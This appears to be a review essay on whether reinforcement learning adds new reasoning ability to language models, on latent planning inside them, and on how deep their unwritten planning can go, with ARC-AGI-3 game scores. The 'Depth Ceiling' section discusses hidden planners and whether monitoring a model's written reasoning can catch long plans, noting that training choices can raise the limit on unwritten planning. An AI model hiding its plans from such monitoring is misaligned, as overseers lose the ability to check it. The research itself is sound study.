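Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model's success rate on single attempts, yet leave it unable to solve some problems that the base model could solve given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when both were allowed few attempts per problem, but fewer when both were allowed many. On one mathematical test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about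 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Another test measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and they resembled answers that the base model tended to give. That test covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

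By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every $k$. Duan and colleagues' bandit network likewise learned more from imitation than from reward.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the falling pass@256 to overtraining. The researchers tracked problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including problems from a test not used in training. When updates came only from the group of problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, but training on easier groups could lower it. A general fall in pass@256 can therefore hide some new successes.

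However, a model may occasionally be able to solve a problem counted as "unsolved". If it has a 0.2% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some apparently new abilities may therefore be old ones that were very rare, and no finite number of attempts can completely distinguish the two.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training has trouble at this boundary. A problem that the model never solves gives it no success to learn from, as with the Sokoban agents of Guez and colleagues. The paper proposes a curriculum, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones.

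Studies of the models' internal activity also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The researchers take this as evidence that training builds new reasoning behaviour. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changed the model's outputs but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both findings could be right, since the first concerns new features across reasoning and the second concerns how a model represents one kind of mistake.

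A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), suggests that such conflicts often result from differences in how well the base model already suits the task. That seems plausible to me. A model trained on millions of worked solutions can do mathematics with little more than selection among methods it has already learned, but it may need to learn much more to play an unfamiliar game. The survey also cites work on combinatorial optimisation, such as finding efficient routes or schedules, in which scores improved because models learned superficial shortcuts.

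Selection still matters for planning. An agent in Sokoban can't undo a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a base model that finds a good plan in one attempt out of 256 is of little use. Raising that chance to 90% could make the ability dependable without adding anything new. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many turns of interaction might do more than training on single answers. LaMer trains this way, but its published comparisons stop at three attempts, too few to show whether the base model could have found the same solutions.

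### Planning without writing

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found signs of planning inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhymes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the main example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It represented the word "rabbit" internally before it reached the end of its line. When the researchers changed this representation, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

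Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on this result. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word (forward planning) and must also cause it to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Suppose a model represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", then writes "is" and "Austin". The representation may cause the model to write "Austin", but "is" would have suited any capital, so this is not backward planning.

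Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has planned the word "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest two models always wrote "a". Performance improved with size, but only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The researchers then changed the features that represented the coming noun. Successful models did worse on "an" sentences when these features were switched off, and unsuccessful models, including those with four and eight billion parameters, did much better when the features were multiplied by five. The middle-sized models had a partial version of the planning mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

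The largest model rhymed couplets correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the rest of the line didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models selected a rhyme sound in advance but mostly didn't adjust the line to it until the end. In a few cases, a feature for a word such as "night" did shape a short phrase like "in the night".

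This improves with scale, as Sharkey would have expected, but it is a weaker form of planning than in the Sokoban networks. Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next takes one step of foresight and no comparison of alternatives. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, across three families of models, information about a coming rhyme became easier to read from the activity at the end of the first line as models grew. But whether changing that activity affected the rhyme depended on the particular model as well as its size.

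Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining encourages so little planning because the next token always comes from the human text, whatever the model predicted. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, it would have to continue from "a". They propose that such training puts more pressure on a model to plan, though their experiments don't test this.

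### Where hidden planning runs out of depth

A longer chain of decisions is a harder test. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped networks of points. Several branches of equal length start at a centre, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. If the branches are A–B–C and D–E–F and the target is F, the answer is D. The connections appear in the prompt, so the model can trace them backward from F to E to D. All branches look alike near the centre, so nothing there shows which one leads to the target.

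The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. In the training experiments, each model was trained on branches of a single length and learned from the final answer, with no credit for partial progress. The table shows the greatest length at which a model did detectably better than guessing, which is a lenient standard.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
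| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with hidden reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. The small transformer failed on ten branches of length three, while Qwen2.5-7B solved that case perfectly. Yet going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth. Models failed on two branches of length six, which have only 13 points, but solved networks with more points and shorter branches, so the total number of points wasn't the obstacle.

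The models could carry out longer plans than they could learn from scratch. Those trained on shorter branches could also handle branches of up to eight points, but those trained directly on branches of six to eight points only guessed. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. A network trained on such a mixture can learn one step and then extend it, whereas one trained only on long problems has to find the entire procedure before it gets any useful signal.

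When the researchers trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved problems that required 20 steps of look-ahead after only 20 training updates. These models could write out their work, and they had also been shown each step. A further experiment helps separate the two effects. The researchers gradually removed the written steps from a small transformer's training, and it learned to handle branches of length six internally, at least when there were only two branches. Being shown the procedure therefore helped even when the model no longer wrote out the steps, though writing allowed much greater depth.

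These models learned from correct answers, so the ceiling may be different for reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. But the result matters for Sharkey's worry about hidden planners, because if long plans have to appear in the text, people can monitor them by reading it. Xu and colleagues see the result as support for such monitoring, as long as the same limits hold outside their simple task. The mixed-length results call for caution, because they show that a different choice of training problems can raise the ceiling considerably.

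### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests agents on interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover how each one works. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model around the time of the March release was 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to the foundation's report *Claude Opus 5*.

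In September, the foundation published two results for another model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the context window. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

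The scores leave little doubt that current agents can learn unfamiliar rules and act on them. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also shows that performance depends heavily on how an agent's memory is handled, as in StreetLearn and in LaMer's experiments with reflections. But neither score shows how the agent chose its moves. It might have compared possible futures, either in writing or internally, or tried things until something worked and remembered the result.

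The scores also don't show which part of a model's development made the difference, because a company may change the pretraining texts, the size, the reinforcement learning tasks and the amount of written reasoning all at once from one model to the next. An overall success rate can hide specific weaknesses. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every model tested chose correct actions less often when it had to specify three steps ahead instead of one. Some models got worse as the record of earlier steps grew, while GPT-5 did best in the middle of a task. Stronger models have since replaced several of those tested, but a single score for a newer model would still hide such differences.

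Researchers could separate some of the factors that may contribute to planning by testing a single model on games whose goal moves after the agent has learned the rules. They could run the same weights with and without written reasoning, and with and without a record of earlier attempts. Repeating these tests before and after reinforcement learning would show what that training contributed. Pretraining is harder to isolate, because a language model without it can't read the game.
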